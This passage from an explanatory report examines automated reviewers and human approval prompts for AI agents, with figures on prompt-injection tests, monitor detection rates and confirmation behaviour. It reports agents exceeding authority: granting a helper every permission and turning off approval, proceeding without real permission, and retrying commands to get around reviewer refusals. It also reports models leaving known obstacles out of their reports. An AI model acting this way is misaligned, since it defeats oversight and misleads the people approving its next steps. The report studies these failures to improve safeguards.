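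In the July prompt-injection test, the firm Trajectory Labs also tested automated reviewers. With the reviewer on, none of the 720 attempts against Claude models succeeded. Almost none succeeded without it either, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since changed its reviewer, so that figure may be out of date.

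The best evidence for office work comes from a monitor that Hossain and colleagues built. It uses ordinary software to trace where each file's contents came from and compares the proposed action with the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions (89.2%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 safe ones. When the researchers used it to block actions by two small models, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

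The monitor depends on good records. For dangers visible only across several steps, its detection rate fell from 86.2% to 63.8% when part of the activity log was missing. It fell to 37.5% when the monitor couldn't compare the action with the user's instructions. A company that connects dozens of office applications may struggle to supply complete records.

Automated review is nevertheless becoming the default. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 of Claude Code uses it by default in interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic announced in October that automated review would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

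### Models that ask before acting

Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, was an early test of whether a model can tell when to ask for confirmation. Without safeguards, it made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance on 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that after training and other safeguards, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, across 607 tasks. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

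Later models scored higher on some kinds of action. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives confirmation scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for other actions. The earlier GPT-5.2 scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94, so there was no clear progress between the two. OpenAI tested Operator differently, so the rise from its 92% is only a rough guide.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often something goes wrong when a model works in realistic office applications. OpenAI tested the model with and without written instructions on when to ask for approval. The tasks were deliberately tricky, with ambiguous requests and similar-looking files, so failures should be rarer in ordinary work.

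| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions | GPT-6 Astra, no instructions | GPT-6 Astra, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
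| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instructions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but its unauthorised messages by only about a third. A model may recognise more easily that a purchase needs approval than that a message does. The newer model did better without the instructions than the older one did with them, but the instructions did not reduce the newer model's data leaks.

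Newer models don't always show more restraint. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's October release partly because the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's next system card, which reports that the GPT-6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A person who relies on such a report to approve the next step may not know about an obstacle that should affect the decision.

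GPT-6 Astra also granted permissions unwisely in OpenAI's simulations of its own employees' coding work. In one simulation, a user asked it to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. It gave the helper every available action across its chat, code and task systems, put it on a schedule, and turned off approval for each action, so no later run would need approval. Serious problems were rare, with 34 in 54,218 simulated tasks.

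Asking for permission also does little good if the agent doesn't wait for a real answer. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. OpenAI separately tested what models do right after an automated reviewer refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by trying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

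A model that misinterprets an action may also fail to request confirmation for it, so these requests can't replace an enforced gate.

### How many dangerous actions get through?

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 permission prompts a year and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The number of dangerous actions that go ahead is

prompts × share dangerous × (1 − detection rate)

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
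|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | about 14 | about 86 |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 89 | 11 |

The detection rates come from Anthropic's experiment, and the share of dangerous prompts is an assumption. Even the automated reviewer lets 11 dangerous actions through, and Willison makes the same point about the 11% it missed in the experiment. Eleven mistakes may not matter when an agent is editing a draft, but they could be disastrous when it is granting administrator roles.

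At the March rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would also wrongly block about 400 of the 99,900 safe actions. Fewer than one in five of the actions it blocked would then be dangerous, and people who keep seeing false alarms may start to dismiss them.

What happens after a block therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the software sends every blocked action to a person who can overrule the reviewer. If that person approves dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, 77 of the 89 that the reviewer blocked will go ahead. With the 11 it missed, that makes 88, about as many as if the average tester had reviewed everything alone. A person would probably be more careful after seeing a warning, but sending blocked actions to a person may not make the system safer.

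Yan's study included a version of this arrangement. For one group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. Participants still approved those seven 46.1% of the time.

One way fewer prompts could help people is by reducing fatigue. If fixed rules settled 90,000 of the safe prompts, a person would review the remaining 10,000, including 100 dangerous ones. If detection then rose from 5% to the 17% that testers managed early in a session, the number of dangerous actions that go ahead would fall only slightly, from 95 to 83.

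Fewer prompts also leave more time for each decision. The median decision time for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study was 33 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 prompts would take about 920 hours, and 10,000 would take about 92. If reviewers also matched the study's detection rate of 76%, 24 dangerous actions would go ahead. This estimate is optimistic because half the requests in the study were unsafe, compared with 1 in 100 here.

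Yan found no sign that fewer prompts alone made people more careful. Participants who saw 10 prompts blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw 18, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A third group set their own rules for types of action and saw about 11 prompts on average. They mostly chose to be asked, but approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

Removing prompts can also let dangerous actions through, because nobody reviews an action that a rule already allows. If the rules that settled 90,000 prompts had allowed 20 of the 100 dangerous actions, those 20 would have gone ahead however carefully people reviewed the rest.

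### Should people still approve actions?

Anthropic wrote in March that automated review was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It added that people who already reviewed every action carefully might be worse off if they switched to it. In August, after the experiment with the testers, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

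This advice is consistent with the experiment. A senior administrator who spends ten minutes on one major change a week works very differently from a tester clicking through dozens of prompts. But there is no good measurement of how many dangerous actions that administrator would catch, and companies can't assume that their own approvers are that careful.

The best reason to keep people involved is that they have information the software lacks. Claude Code's automated reviewer isn't given the results of tool calls, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up when the agent tries to cancel a job. A project lead may know that a contractor has just quit, or that a customer agreed to a discount over the phone.

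Accountability is another reason to require human approval. When a company signs a contract or gives someone control of its mail system, a person with the authority to do so should have made the decision. That person can explain it later and correct it if it was wrong. But a name in a log provides little accountability if the person approved 200 requests that afternoon. It may also shift the blame for a badly designed system onto an employee who could not realistically have read them all.

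Automated reviewers also have weaknesses that a company can't fix by itself. Thousands of companies may use the same product, so an attacker who finds a gap could use it against many of them. A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent if their models share blind spots. The first version of Claude Code's reviewer, for example, ran on a Claude model, as did the agent it checked.

Software and automated reviewers should handle most actions, and people should review the few that need their knowledge or authority, such as a major role grant or an unusual promise to a customer. The automated reviewer should check these actions too, before the person sees them.

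A company can also test its own approvers, much as Anthropic did. A few times a month, the software could show an approver a fake request for a clearly excessive role, or a fake email with the wrong attachment. Approving either would do nothing. The company should also count how many legitimate requests approvers refuse, to measure false alarms. The results would be more relevant to the company than any figure from a coding study, because they would come from its own approvers and the kinds of requests they handle.
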